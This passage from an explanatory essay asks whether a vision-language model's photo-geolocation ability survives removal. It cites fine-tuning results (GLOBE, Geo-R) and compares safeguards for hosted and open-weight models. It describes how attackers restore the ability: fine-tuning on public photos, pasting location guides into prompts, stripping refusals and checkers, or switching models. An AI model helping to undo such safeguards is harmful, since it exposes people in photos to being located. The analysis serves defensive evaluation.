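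A new VLM trained on an old one's outputs can still learn to connect *pastelaria* with Portugal if the old model makes that connection when someone asks about pastries. Developers also tend to build VLMs around an existing vision encoder. If the new model reuses CLIP, its image features still carry location information, and the attacker only has to train the language model to use it.

### What ordinary geolocation training adds

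Even if a developer removed the ability completely, an attacker could train the model to geolocate, and researchers have published ways of doing so. In *Recognition through Reasoning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight VLM, on 33,000 photos from social media to produce a model they call GLOBE. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each photo and learns to favour the ones that score best. The table shows GLOBE's accuracy on 12,000 other photos from the same collection and on the older benchmark IM2GPS3K.

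| Model | Right city | Right country | IM2GPS3K, within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 37.33% | 78.38% | 32.53% |
| GLOBE | 53.16% | 88.54% | 40.18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.45% | 82.97% | 35.77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.78% | 89.87% | 46.85% |

After fine-tuning on 33,000 photos, the small model outperformed a model from the same family about ten times its size. It almost matched GPT-4.1 on the first test, but the gap was wider on IM2GPS3K. The first test was easier than ordinary photos would be, because Li and colleagues had discarded pictures that larger models couldn't place correctly.

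Part of each answer's score came from extra labels, such as whether the photo contained enough clues to locate it. But most of the gain didn't depend on these labels. A version rewarded only for naming the right country and city still reached 50.27% and 87.31%. Plain fine-tuning on example answers, which is simpler to run, reached 46.38% and 84.92%.

*Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes Geo-R, a system that makes the labels even easier to produce. It uses fixed rules, rather than another model, to convert each photo's coordinates into a country, province and city, and it rewards guesses according to their distance from the true location. The model and code are public.

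These gains also show why the recovery test has to fine-tune the original model as well as the restricted one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained almost 16 points on cities even though it had no restriction to undo. If a tester fine-tuned only the restricted model and then compared it with the original, they could mistake ordinary improvement for recovered knowledge.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B already named the right country for 78% of the photos before training, so the 33,000 training photos mostly sharpened an ability it already had. A model that had truly lost the ability would presumably need more. Li and colleagues list an older image classifier, ISNs, which was trained on 4 million geotagged photos and placed 28% of IM2GPS3K within 25 km, less than Qwen2.5-VL-7B managed before this training. A modern VLM with its general knowledge intact would probably need fewer than 4 million photos to match the classifier,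 though nobody seems to have measured this, and an attacker can download 4 million photos in any case.

Exact sites are harder to recover. Li and colleagues note that reasoning from architecture, language and vegetation can narrow a photo down to a region but often can't distinguish places that are close together. To find the exact balcony in Lisbon, a model needs to know that part of the city, which photos of Porto won't teach it. Relearning every street in the world would be a large project, but someone who cares about only one city would need far less retraining, as the gains from retraining CLIP on photos of Los Angeles suggest.

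### Hosted and open-weight models

If a developer hosts a model and doesn't offer fine-tuning, outsiders can't retrain it to reveal a photo's location, so even a plain refusal only has to hold up against prompts. The recovery test is still worth running in-house, because a high recovered share would mean that the ability is still in the weights and that a cleverly worded prompt might elicit it.

A developer who does sell fine-tuning can't rely on inspecting the uploaded examples, because the work on harmless fine-tuning shows that innocent-looking data can bring back what a model was supposed to have lost. It is safer to test every retrained model on a standard set of location questions before the customer gets access to it. Safeguards outside the weights also help. Hu and colleagues point to prompt filters as a simple defence against their own attack, and a separate checker keeps working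 whatever the customer has done to the model.

A company that hosts its model can also restore removed knowledge for selected users. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. They suggest that a company could therefore connect a model to a restricted database only for trusted users. An emergency service could get a geolocation guide or a search tool along with the model, while everyone else got the model alone. With open weights, anyone can get around the removal by pasting a guide to Portuguese street signs into the prompt.

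Open-weight models lose most of these protections on release. Anyone who downloads one can leave out the system prompt and the checker and train away a refusal, and the developer can't recall the copies. Removing the model's ability to infer locations adds protection only if the removal survives fine-tuning, and that protection is the work needed to relearn the ability. Relearning countries and large cities may take a few days of work with free photos, and exact sites could take considerably more.

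An attacker can avoid fine-tuning altogether by switching to another downloadable model, such as Kimi K3 or Geo-R. A developer who removes geolocation from a new open-weight model therefore protects people mainly from users who wouldn't bother to switch. Attackers can get around restrictions on hosted models the same way once open-weight models catch up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months, so a refusal by the best hosted geolocator may keep its level of accuracy out of reach for about that long.
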